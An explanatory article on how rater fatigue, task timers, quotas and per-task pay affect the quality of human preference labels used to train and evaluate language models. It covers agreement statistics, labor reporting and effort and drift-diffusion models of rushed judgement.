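# Rater fatigue and time pressure in human feedback for language models

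## How preference labels are collected and what a careful one takes

Rater fatigue and time pressure can change how people judge the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers pay people to read two responses to the same request and say which is better, then use the answers to train and test models. These people are raters (annotators or labelers in much of the literature), and each judgement they record is a preference label. Raters often work against a timer, a quota or a long queue. How much harm that does depends first on what a careful label requires.

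### From comparisons to a trained model

Most preference labels are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a rule that rewards good behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as deriving the objective from people's feedback instead. This suits language because most people can compare two paragraphs, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one.

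Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and sample two or more responses to each of many prompts. Raters compare the responses, and their judgments become the preference labels. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on these labels to score any response, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. AI systems now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, and the mix of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models is not public, but Lambert reports that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

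The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. With a = 2 and b = 1, the probability that A is preferred is about 0.73, and with equal scores it is 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of each label's probability. In the first example, a label for A incurs a loss of 0.31 and a label for B a loss of 1.31, so a label for B changes the scores more. The loss is the same whether the rater chose B after finding a real flaw in A or without finishing A.

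### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user asks what to do about a dog that has eaten chocolate, and the model produces two responses of 500 words each. A careful rater starts with the prompt and works out what this person needs, including anything implied, such as urgency. She reads both responses to the end and looks up the claims that matter most, here probably the dangerous dose and the advice on when to call a vet. Then she has to weigh qualities that can't be measured on the same scale, since one response may be more accurate and the other easier to follow in a panic. She picks one and, if the interface asks for a reason, writes it.

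The developer receives only the rater's choice and perhaps a reason. The rater must make a choice and fill in a reason if one is required, but "more detailed and better organized" fits many responses, and anyone can write it after a glance at the headings. The label doesn't show whether she read the responses fully, checked their claims or weighed their merits. At most, the software logs the handling time, which is the total time she spent on the task. Checking facts is probably the easiest step to drop, since it is slow and often changes nothing when the claims turn out to be true. Giving an answer that will be accepted without doing the full work of judging is known as satisficing. A satisficing rater will often be right, because in many pairs the better response is obvious from the first few lines.

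Some projects try to make raters take steps they might otherwise skip. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 comparisons between long AI-written research reports, using 16 raters who all had at least a master's degree. Their guidelines explicitly aimed to stop raters from settling on a preference after skimming the opening paragraphs. Each rater first noted what the query asked for, then read both reports in full without comparing them. Raters then reread the reports side by side and judged them on four criteria, in order of priority: whether the report addressed the need behind the query, usefulness, completeness, and coherence. Finally, they chose one report, with no ties allowed, and wrote one to three sentences on the main reason. The researchers used these reasons for auditing, not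 for training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of comparisons across many tasks and languages, also required a justification of one or two sentences.

### How long the reading takes

Reading speed limits how quickly a rater can carefully compare two responses. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, well below the 300 that textbooks often give. At that rate, reading two 500-word responses takes a little over four minutes, before the rater checks any claims. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need about 3.3 to 5.7 minutes for the same pair. People reading English as a second language are slower.

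These figures come from studies of reading, not of choosing between chatbot responses. A rater may take longer because they reread, or may legitimately save time by stopping early when one response is plainly wrong. There is less room to read faster. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have different speeds for different purposes, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it, and he cites earlier work showing that nobody can exceed 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. A rater who handles the pair of 500-word responses in one minute is at that limit, with no time left to think.

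Looking up three claims at a minute each, then taking another minute to weigh the responses and write a reason, brings the total for one comparison to about eight minutes. Throughput is then about seven labels per hour of rater time. The three lookups are an assumption, and some prompts, such as a request for a limerick, need none.

Lv and colleagues encouraged raters to spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flagged any judgement made in under three minutes to be redone. At 240 words a minute, a rater can read 720 words in three minutes, so those flagged could not have read two long reports. A rater who took four minutes and read under a thousand words would still have passed. Even the full 15 minutes covers only 3,600 words, and the procedure called for reading everything twice. Minimum times like this one are less common in discussions of rating work than task timers, which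 cap handling time or set a target for it.

### Measuring agreement

Since nobody can observe careful reading directly, researchers usually fall back on agreement: how often two raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same label to the same item. Raw percentages need a correction, because two people tossing coins between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa takes out the part that chance would produce:

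kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The raters in the research-report project agreed on 71.4% of judgements. They had two options, shown in random order, so chance agreement was about 50%, and kappa comes to (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.43. Lv and colleagues report 0.428 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. By convention that is moderate agreement, from well-educated raters who had been told to take their time. Agreement was higher on law (0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

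Kappa can be zero even when two raters almost always agree, if nearly every label is the same. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should use what it remembers about a user, one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero because a rater who accepts everything would match the other just as often by chance. We can't tell from the 99.5% whether the two would agree on a bad pair.

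Choices made after the rating also affect measured agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had three to five raters per item and kept the three labels that agreed most with each other. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but agreement among the kept labels will be higher than agreement among all the raters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate long answers, found that agreement depended on how ties were treated and which systems were compared. Raters agreed much more when the systems were clearly good, middling and bad than when several were close in quality.

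### How much raters ordinarily disagree

MultiPref, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, is one of the most useful datasets for this question. It holds about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four raters, two of them ordinary crowd workers and two screened for expertise. Raters could rate the two responses as tied or mark one as slightly or significantly better. The 189 raters came from the recruitment site Prolific and judged about 225 pairs each.

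Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs, even after excluding pairs where everyone had given only ties or slight preferences. In 11% of all pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred response A while another significantly preferred response B. Kappa, weighted to penalize opposite answers more than neighboring ones, was 0.27.

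*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a newer analysis of the same data, reports that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. The analysis uses three categories (A, B and tie), so a disagreement apparently includes cases where one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner. If the three categories were equally common, people guessing at random would disagree two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for two categories. Jha gives no separate figure for how often the two experts chose opposite winners.

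The paper also compares expert and crowd labels on 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The expert label differed from the crowd label on 23.6% of these items, but the two groups picked opposite winners on only 9.2%. So in about three-fifths of the differences, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. If the experts' disagreements with each other divide similarly, reversals are a minority of that 50.1%, though still a large number of labels. The similarity is a guess, since these items are the easier ones.

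Jha also found that the expert and crowd groups disagreed close to 50% of the time, whether the gap in quality between the two models that wrote the responses was large or small. This was under a rule for breaking ties within each group. The result seems to conflict with the finding in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that raters agree less when systems are close in quality. But Jha compared two groups of raters, while the other paper compared individuals, and two models that differ greatly on average may still write similarly good responses to a given prompt.

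### Why disagreement is poor evidence of haste

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement between raters reflects personal preference, not mistakes. They sorted examples of disagreement from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, an earlier relative of HelpSteer3, into ten causes, allowing more than one per example. Length was the most common cause in MultiPref, at 38%. For the question "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", one response had 356 words and the other 53, and a person can reasonably want either. Ambiguous prompts and formatting each accounted for 20%, and factual errors and broken outputs together accounted for 14%. Overall, the researchers judged that matters such as length, complexity and ambiguity influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

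That is good evidence against treating every minority label as an error, but weaker evidence that the raters took care, because the researchers worked from the finished labels and the texts. If a rater skims both responses and picks the longer one, the resulting disagreement looks the same as a difference in taste about length. Sorting the examples also took judgement. When three of the researchers classified the same examples independently, their kappa was just under 0.6.

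Raters can agree closely without being careful. Two hurried raters who both judge responses by length will usually choose the same one. Because their error is systematic, leaning in one direction, adding more raters with the same habit won't average it out.

The key quantity is the flip rate, the share of labels that are the reverse of what the same rater would give with enough time and rest. Estimating it requires the same rater, or randomly assigned groups of raters, to judge the same material under different conditions. Comparing one rater with another isn't enough, because people differ even when they are careful.

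### Time pressure, workload and fatigue

Time pressure, workload and fatigue are different conditions, but studies often change more than one of them at once. Time pressure is a limit on the time for the task in hand, as when a rater has two minutes for a pair that needs eight. Workload is how much work a rater must do in a day or a week. Fatigue is a change in a rater's judgements caused by the work already done. Time pressure can be severe even for a rested rater on the first item of the morning, and fatigue can occur without any time pressure.

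In the research-report project, the three-minute flag discouraged rushing on a single pair. To limit fatigue, the guidelines also capped raters at 30 pairs a day and banned working more than four hours without a break. Thirty pairs at the recommended pace still takes five to seven and a half hours of close reading. With three judgements on each of 5,651 pairs, the 16 raters averaged about 1,060 comparisons each, which would take at least 35 days at the cap. Lv and colleagues did not vary these limits, so their data can't show which of them helped.

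In ordinary rating work, heavy workload, time pressure and fatigue often occur together. A rater assigned 60 pairs in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, so a heavier workload creates time pressure even without a timer. By late afternoon she is also tired and perhaps behind schedule, which leaves less time for each remaining pair. A rater who speeds up over a session may be cutting corners, or may have learned the guidelines and no longer need to look them up. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a person's preferences among the field's open questions. A fall in agreement toward the end of a shift could come from any of these factors, or from harder items that happened to arrive late.

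## Task timers, quotas and pay

Raters seldom set their own pace. A developer such as Google usually pays a contracting firm to hire them, and one of the two companies decides how long a task should take. On some projects, the software reassigns the task if a rater takes too long. On others, slow raters lose pay or worry that a slow average will get them fired.

### Reported time limits

Alba (2023), in the Bloomberg story *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, used internal documents and interviews with contract workers to report on the raters for Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. The documents set some deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Pay started at $14 an hour, and six workers told Bloomberg that their tasks had become more numerous and more complex over the previous year, as Google tried to catch up with OpenAI.

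Whether three minutes is too short depends on what Google wanted from the rating. Under its guidelines, raters could judge helpfulness from what they already knew or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. In one example, an answer gave the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film, and Google treated the error as minor. Google also told Bloomberg that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Three minutes could be plenty of time to rate tone. But raters were also told to make sure that responses contained no inaccurate or misleading information, and one example concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. With a three-minute limit, a rater would have to both read and check such an answer in that time.

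Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the contracting firm Appen, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the required speed could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged raters for taking their time. Google disputed this and said that Appen handled all performance reviews. Appen did not respond.

Two reports from 2025 describe similar pressure on Gemini's raters. The Guardian reported that their task timer had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and WIRED described a project with five-minute timers. One rater told the Guardian that she had to work faster while handling topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to *AI Grunt Work*, Futurism's article on the newspaper's findings. Many of these raters worked for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. When Fraizer (2025) asked about their conditions in reporting *The Human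 Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, Google replied that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Google also says that the ratings matter less than raters suppose. It told Bloomberg in 2023 that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", and it told the Guardian much the same in 2025, adding that they help measure how well its systems work. If so, a careless rating would distort a test result rather than a training signal, which would still matter if developers use the results to choose between versions of a model. But some of the work sounds closer to training than to testing. Ricardo Levario, a former teacher whom GlobalLogic hired in 2023, told Fraizer that he often graded and rewrote AI responses or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

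The eight-minute comparison in the previous section would fit within a 15-minute timer but not a five-minute one, and three minutes would not even cover the reading. This is only a rough check, because some tasks involve a single short answer and others a long document. The cut from 30 minutes to 15 is also hard to interpret without knowing how long raters took before it. If most were finishing in 12 minutes, the cut made little difference to them.

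For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. Some of these workers get an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those who do felt that it was often too short to complete the task accurately. In addition, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, which presumably makes any time limit harder to meet. The survey covered data work in general, including rating search results, so these figures are not specific to preference labels.

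The average task time works poorly as a limit on each task because hard tasks take longer than average. Suppose careful rating takes ten minutes per pair on average, with easy pairs taking five and hard ones twenty. A rater who only has to meet that average over a shift can use the time she saves on easy pairs for the hard ones. If she has to finish every pair in ten minutes, she must cut short the hard ones, where extra checking is most likely to change the label.

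Accounts from 2026 suggest that the pressure has reached better-paid specialists. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who train AI through online platforms, and nearly all of them described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. In a personal blog post, *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes work that included reviewing AI output. The software timed each task, calculated his performance from those times and gave the task to someone else if he ran over. He had to rush even though he considered himself quick with a computer.

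A single blog post is weak evidence, but these accounts come from several firms over three years, and in the Bard case internal documents support them. They are good evidence that many raters work under limits they find too short, but poor evidence about label quality, because neither the journalists nor the union had raters judge the same pairs again with more time. Nobody knows how many labels the timers reversed. The people who spoke were also not a random sample. Raters with a grievance have more reason to answer a union's survey or a reporter's message, although fear of losing the job may keep others quiet. Experiments that limit judging time, covered in a later section, are better evidence on accuracy.

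Fixed daily quotas are less prominent in these reports than timers. The closest example in the Bard story is a writing task rather than a rating task, in which Accenture workers had to file as many creative responses to prompts as they could each day. A timer also implies a quota, since an eight-hour shift holds 32 tasks at 15 minutes each and 96 at five minutes each.

### Pay per task

Raters who earn a fixed amount per task may rush even if nobody times them. Platforms such as Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, hire people as independent contractors and pay them by the task, as Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, notes. The rater's hourly income then depends on her speed:

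hourly pay = pay per task × 60 / minutes per task

AlpacaFarm, a 2023 research project on training language models from human and simulated feedback, paid raters $0.25 per pair of responses, assuming that a comparison takes one minute. That works out to $15 an hour. The table shows hourly pay at other speeds and the rate per pair needed to keep it at $15.

| Time per pair | Hourly pay at $0.25 a pair | Rate needed for $15 an hour |
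|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $30.00 | $0.125 |
| 1 minute | $15.00 | $0.25 |
| 4 minutes | $3.75 | $1.00 |
| 8 minutes | $1.88 | $2.00 |

One minute is a plausible assumption when each response is 100 words, since a rater can read both and make a quick decision in that time. But if responses get longer and the rate stays the same, a rater who needs four minutes to read a pair properly earns $3.75 an hour, while one who glances at it for 30 seconds earns eight times as much. The platform pays the same for both labels as long as they pass any checks.

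Raising the rate per pair would help careful raters, but they could still earn more by rushing. At $1 a pair, a rater who spends four minutes on each pair earns $15 an hour, while one who spends 30 seconds earns $120. The difference is $105 an hour, up from $26.25 at the old rate. A fair rate may still improve the labels, because raters who can make a living from careful work are under less pressure to rush, and many people would rather do a job well.

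When a platform pays by the task, an advertised hourly rate holds only for someone who works at the speed the platform assumed. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's account of research by Julián Posada.

Unpaid waiting lowers effective hourly pay further. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, respondents' median pay was $15 an hour, and their median paid week was 29 hours. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. For someone at both medians, eight unpaid hours a week would reduce effective pay to about $11.76 an hour. This gives workers a reason to take tasks quickly when they appear, particularly if other people are competing for them.

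### Hourly pay and the threat of losing work

A rater paid a true hourly wage gains nothing directly by finishing early, since she earns more by spending eight minutes on a pair of responses than three. Her employer worries that she will stretch out a short task or do something else on paid time. A manager can't see whether someone looking at a screen is thinking hard or daydreaming, so a timer is an understandable precaution.

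The risk of losing their jobs gives raters a reason to keep up with the timer. Generalist raters at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour in 2025, and "super raters", most of whom had master's or doctoral degrees, earned $20 or more. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of that year, and that some found out only when their logins stopped working. Managers then told one team that its workload would increase. Later in 2025 about 200 more raters lost their jobs, and many of them believed it was because they had complained about pay, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of WIRED's reporting. None of these accounts links the layoffs to slow work, but the layoffs help explain why a rater might take a timer seriously even if nobody has told her what happens when she misses it.

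Some 2026 projects appear to combine hourly pay with a hard time limit. "Victoria", a communications specialist who spoke to the Turkish news site Bianet under a pseudonym, evaluated AI output for a leading lab through a staffing platform and could watch her earnings rise in real time. The client then sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she says tasks that ran over went unpaid. If she lost payment for the entire task, then at an illustrative $30 an hour, a rater who submits at the 15-minute limit would earn $7.50, and one who takes another minute to check a doubtful claim would earn nothing. If she lost only the pay for the minutes past the limit, that check would cost a rater about 50 cents. Either way, a rater near the deadline is better off financially submitting whatever answer she has.

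The project also tripled its workforce, and other people claimed new tasks within seconds. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but over her last two weeks she billed three hours in total. She suspected that the client had hired extra people so that no task would sit idle, though the client may have wanted the data sooner.

Disputes over unpaid time have also reached the courts. Infobae reports that a lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, of controlling contractors' hours, monitoring their screens and deducting hours before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration. In California, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. As of November 17, 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval. Both cases bear on how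 far raters can count on being paid for slow work, though neither is about the accuracy of labels.

### A model of how hard raters try

Economists use principal–agent models to study cases where one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for effort the principal can't observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies such a model to preference labels. In this model, a rater judges a pair of responses carefully with probability η and otherwise labels it at random. Careful judging takes effort, so she chooses η based on how it affects her pay.

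A random choice between two responses matches her careful judgement half the time. The flip rate is therefore

flip rate = (1 − η) / 2

A rater who is careful on 80% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest has a flip rate of 10%, while one who guesses on every pair has a flip rate of 50%. Low effort is easy to underestimate because even if a rater guesses on 40% of pairs, 80% of her labels still match those she would have given with care.

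Liu and colleagues conclude that a bonus works best together with a way of assessing the labels, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the developer checks a share m of a rater's labels against trusted answers and pays a bonus b for each match. A careful rater matches the trusted answer with probability q, and a random one with probability one-half. Judging one more pair carefully therefore raises her expected bonus by

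m × b × (q − ½)

The bonus b, however large, has no effect on effort without monitoring (m = 0). Monitoring also has no effect on effort if there is no bonus and nothing else depends on the check.

Suppose a careful judgement takes three minutes longer than a random one, and the rater could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. Care then costs her $0.75 a pair in lost earnings. If careful judgements match the trusted answer 90% of the time and random ones 50%, the bonus makes up for that loss only when m × b, the share of labels checked times the bonus per match, reaches about $1.88. That requires a bonus of $1.88 per match if every label is checked, or $18.75 if one in ten is checked, which is 75 times AlpacaFarm's rate per pair.

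Honest disagreement between raters makes this more expensive. The raters in Lv and colleagues' project agreed on only 71% of judgements. If the developer can check a label only against another rater's opinion, q may be closer to 0.7 than to 0.9. At 0.7, the gain from care is half as large, so the bonus has to double, to $37.50 per match with one label in ten checked. A developer can raise q by checking only pairs with an obvious winner, but a rater could then do well by making an effort only on pairs that look like tests.

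These dollar figures are illustrations, not estimates of what any company should pay. They leave out pride in the work and concern about the product, which some raters clearly have. Stackhouse, for example, had nothing obvious to gain by writing to Congress about Bard's quality. The following month Appen dismissed him and five colleagues, citing business conditions, while the six alleged retaliation for organizing. Appen later reinstated them. The threat of dismissal can also motivate raters as a bonus would, because someone earning the survey's median of $435 a week has far more at stake in keeping the job than in any single label.

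The effect of monitoring therefore depends on what the company measures. A rater who can lose her place for inaccurate labels has reason to raise η, but one who can lose it for slow labels has reason to lower η on any pair she can't judge carefully in time. Salomons describes performance measures based on time alone. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software so that they don't cut corners. Such software can catch people who bill for hours they didn't work, but it is much less useful for telling whether a rater with two responses open is actually comparing them.

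The model's weakest assumption is that a rater who isn't careful chooses at random. If she uses a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, many of her labels will be right, so her flip rate could be lower than the model predicts. Her errors, however, will be systematic.

### Random choices and AI-made ratings

Some raters say they choose at random. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026, 404 Media) quotes a contractor who has worked on models for several companies and who either picks a response at random, without paying attention, or deliberately picks the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but also felt "paid to make AI worse". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reproduces this part of the interview.

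The random choices correspond to η = 0 in the model above. The deliberately bad choices are worse than anything the model allows. If the contractor can tell which response is better, choosing the other one reverses the label every time, and each reversed label cancels out an honest one. Finding the worst response also requires comparing the responses with some care. The contractor described this as sabotage and did not blame a timer, so longer deadlines might have changed nothing.

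Using AI to finish the work seems to be more common, although nobody has published a count. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. An internal document shows that at least one of these projects can involve more than 10,000 people. All three contractors said the rules prohibit AI, and two said people had been removed for using it. One said colleagues use it "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor had wanted "a little boost" and found no joy in the job, so boredom may explain the AI use at least as well as haste does.

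OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The ban also covers the people who review other contractors' work, who may not even use the writing assistant Grammarly. Reviewers treat very fast work as one sign of language model use, so a contractor can get into trouble for working too fast on one project and too slowly on another.

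An AI-made rating could be more accurate than a tired person's guess, particularly on a factual question that the rater had no time to research. But the developer has paid for a human opinion and recorded the AI's rating as one. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will share its preferences and mistakes, and the raters will agree more often only because they used the same source.

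## A model of how accuracy depends on decision time

The effort model in the previous section allows only two kinds of judgement, careful and random. Most hurried judgements probably fall in between, since a rater who has spent three minutes on a pair knows more about it than one who has spent thirty seconds. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, allows for these intermediate cases by relating how often a person makes the right choice between two options to how long she takes. Psychologists have tested it on choices that take seconds or less, so applying it to minutes of reading is an extrapolation. The formulas are still worth working through, because some kinds of haste only add noise to the labels while others change what a reward model learns.

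### How evidence adds up to a choice

The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence. Suppose a rater is comparing the two responses about the dog that ate chocolate. Her total starts at zero. It goes up when she notices something in favor of response A, such as a clear warning to call a vet, and down when she notices something in favor of B. Some of what she notices is misleading, so the total fluctuates, but on average it moves toward the better response. She chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary, +a, and B if it reaches a lower boundary, −a. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, likens the process to a tug-of-war.

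The drift, v, is the average speed at which the rater's net evidence moves toward the better response. As with the flip rate, "better" means better by her own considered judgement. The drift is high when one response is plainly better, and low when the two are close or she doesn't know the subject well enough to tell them apart. The boundary, a, is the amount of net evidence she requires before she stops.

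If the random part of the evidence has a variance of one per unit of time, and the rater starts with no leaning either way, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as av grows. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) apply these formulas to reward models and credit them to Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), who studied visual judgements. The model's unit of time has no fixed length, so only comparisons between times are meaningful.

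The model represents haste as a lower boundary. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) had people judge which way a field of dots was moving. They could explain the effect of telling people to be fast instead of accurate by changing only the boundary, and the effect of making the motion harder to see by changing only the drift.

For a fairly close pair, with v = 0.5, a rater with a boundary of 2 is right 88% of the time and takes 3.05 units of time on average. If she lowers her boundary to 1, her average time falls to 0.92 units, but her accuracy falls to 73%, so her flip rate rises from 12% to 27%.

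### What extra time buys

The same pair shows how quickly the accuracy gained from extra time shrinks. The last column of the table gives the accuracy gained per extra unit of time, compared with the row above or, for the first row, with a coin toss.

| Boundary | Accuracy | Mean time | Gain per extra unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 25 points |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 | 7 points |
| 3 | 95% | 5.43 | 3 points |
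| 4 | 98% | 7.71 | 1 point |

These times are averages, and they depend on the rater being free to stop early on some pairs and continue on others. Krajbich notes that, under reasonable assumptions, stopping at a boundary takes the least time on average for a given accuracy. If the rater instead spent the same fixed time on every pair with v = 0.5 and then chose whichever response was ahead, she would need about 5.6 units to reach 88% accuracy, compared with an average of 3.05 when stopping at a boundary. This is another reason to prefer a target for average time over a limit on each task.

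Close pairs need far more time than obvious ones. To keep the same accuracy, the product av has to stay constant, so a rater facing half the drift needs twice the boundary and four times as long. At v = 0.25, reaching 88% accuracy takes about 12.2 units of time. The next table shows the effect of cutting the boundary from 2 to 1 at different drifts.

| Drift | Accuracy, boundary 2 | Mean time | Accuracy, boundary 1 | Mean time | Accuracy lost |
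|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 3.95 | 55% | 1.00 | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 | 73% | 0.92 | 15 points |
| 1 | 98% | 1.93 | 88% | 0.76 | 10 points |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 points |

Rushing lowers accuracy most on pairs that are close but that a careful rater can still tell apart. It has little effect on obvious pairs. When two responses are almost equal, even a careful rater does little better than guessing, so rushing can't lower accuracy much.

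The table also shows why a short handling time is ambiguous. A careful rater on an obvious pair (v = 2, a = 2) takes 1.00 unit and is almost never wrong, while a hasty rater on a close pair (v = 0.5, a = 1) takes 0.92 units and is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that response times also reflect each rater's usual speed and the complexity of the task, so they compare times only within similar groups, such as one rater's own labels.

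### How haste changes the learned scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. In the drift-diffusion model, the log-odds are 2av, where a is still the boundary and v is positive when the evidence favors A. A reward model trained on these labels will therefore learn a score gap of 2av, which mixes how much better A is with how much evidence the rater required.

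If all raters share the same preferences and each halves her boundary on every pair, every score gap halves, so gaps of 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The reward model still ranks the responses in the same order and keeps the gaps in proportion, but it predicts choices closer to 50–50. Halving the boundaries doesn't favor any kind of response, but it makes the labels noisier, so it takes more of them to establish which response is better.

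Time pressure is unlikely to affect all comparisons equally. Suppose raters have enough time to use a boundary of 2 for short responses, but the timer forces them to use a boundary of 1 for long ones. If a factual error produces a drift of 0.5 in both cases, it creates a score gap of 2 between short responses and 1 between long ones. The reward model would then learn to penalize the same error half as much in a long response.

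When some raters are more rushed than others, their preferences count for less. If half the raters prefer A with a drift of 0.5, the other half prefer B equally strongly, and everyone has a boundary of 2, each response wins half the labels. If only the raters who prefer A are rushed, and their boundary drops to 1, A wins 73% of their labels and 12% of the others', or 42.5% overall. The reward model would then score B higher even though opinion is evenly split. Something like this could happen if raters who read English as a second language face the same timer as native readers and also tend to prefer simpler wording.

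A timer can rush some comparisons more than others even if all raters read at the same speed. It cuts off judgements that haven't yet reached a boundary, and those are mostly the close ones. Raters therefore decide close pairs, but not obvious ones, on less evidence than they wanted, which makes small differences in quality look smaller than they should compared with large ones.

Hurrying all raters equally can change which option wins when their preferences differ. Suppose two raters mildly prefer A (v = 0.4) and one strongly prefers B (v = 1.2 in the other direction). At a boundary of 2, the first two choose A 83% of the time and the third almost never does, so A gets 56% of the labels. If haste lowers the boundary to 1, the first two choose A only 69% of the time and the third still chooses B 92% of the time, so A's share falls to 49%. The hurried labels are closer to the average preference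 in this example, because the average drift favors B.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices of people with different tastes may not recover their average preference, even with unlimited data. Their remedy uses response times, which the standard datasets don't record. It also assumes that all raters share one boundary, which is probably false when raters work under different timers or pay schemes.

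### From snacks to chatbot responses

The best-known early test of the model on preferences used snack foods. In *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) had eight Caltech students rate 50 foods and then make 750 choices between pairs in each of two conditions. The students answered only when they were sure in one condition and as quickly as possible in the other. Afterward they had to eat the food they had picked in one randomly selected trial, which gave them a reason to choose well. Under time pressure, the average response time fell from 574 to 426 milliseconds, and the share of choices that matched the students' own ratings fell from 83.2% to 75.7%. The model's fitted boundary dropped by about 40%.

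That is roughly what the model predicts, but the evidence is weak. With only eight students, the fall in accuracy was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.09), and two of them became more accurate under time pressure. The drift also seemed to vary more from trial to trial, which would mean that hurried students had a less reliable sense of what they wanted.

In a larger study, *The Hare and the Tortoise*, Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) found that people who had to judge brightness quickly required less evidence (a lower boundary) and also took in evidence of poorer quality (a lower drift). They found the same in data on recognizing words and remembering them. If a rushed rater's boundary falls from 2 to 1 and her drift also falls from 0.5 to 0.3, her accuracy drops to 65%, compared with 73% if only the boundary falls. The simple formulas may therefore understate how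 much rushing reduces accuracy.

Choices that take slightly longer show a similar pattern. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, polled 42 students and 164 online workers on questions such as which of two films they preferred. Students took about two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and L'Hôpital, and 89% chose Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and were more evenly divided. The online workers were faster than the students on average (2.11 seconds against 3.18) and split more evenly. Wang and Zaman attribute this to lower engagement, which is plausible, but the workers may also have had more varied tastes.

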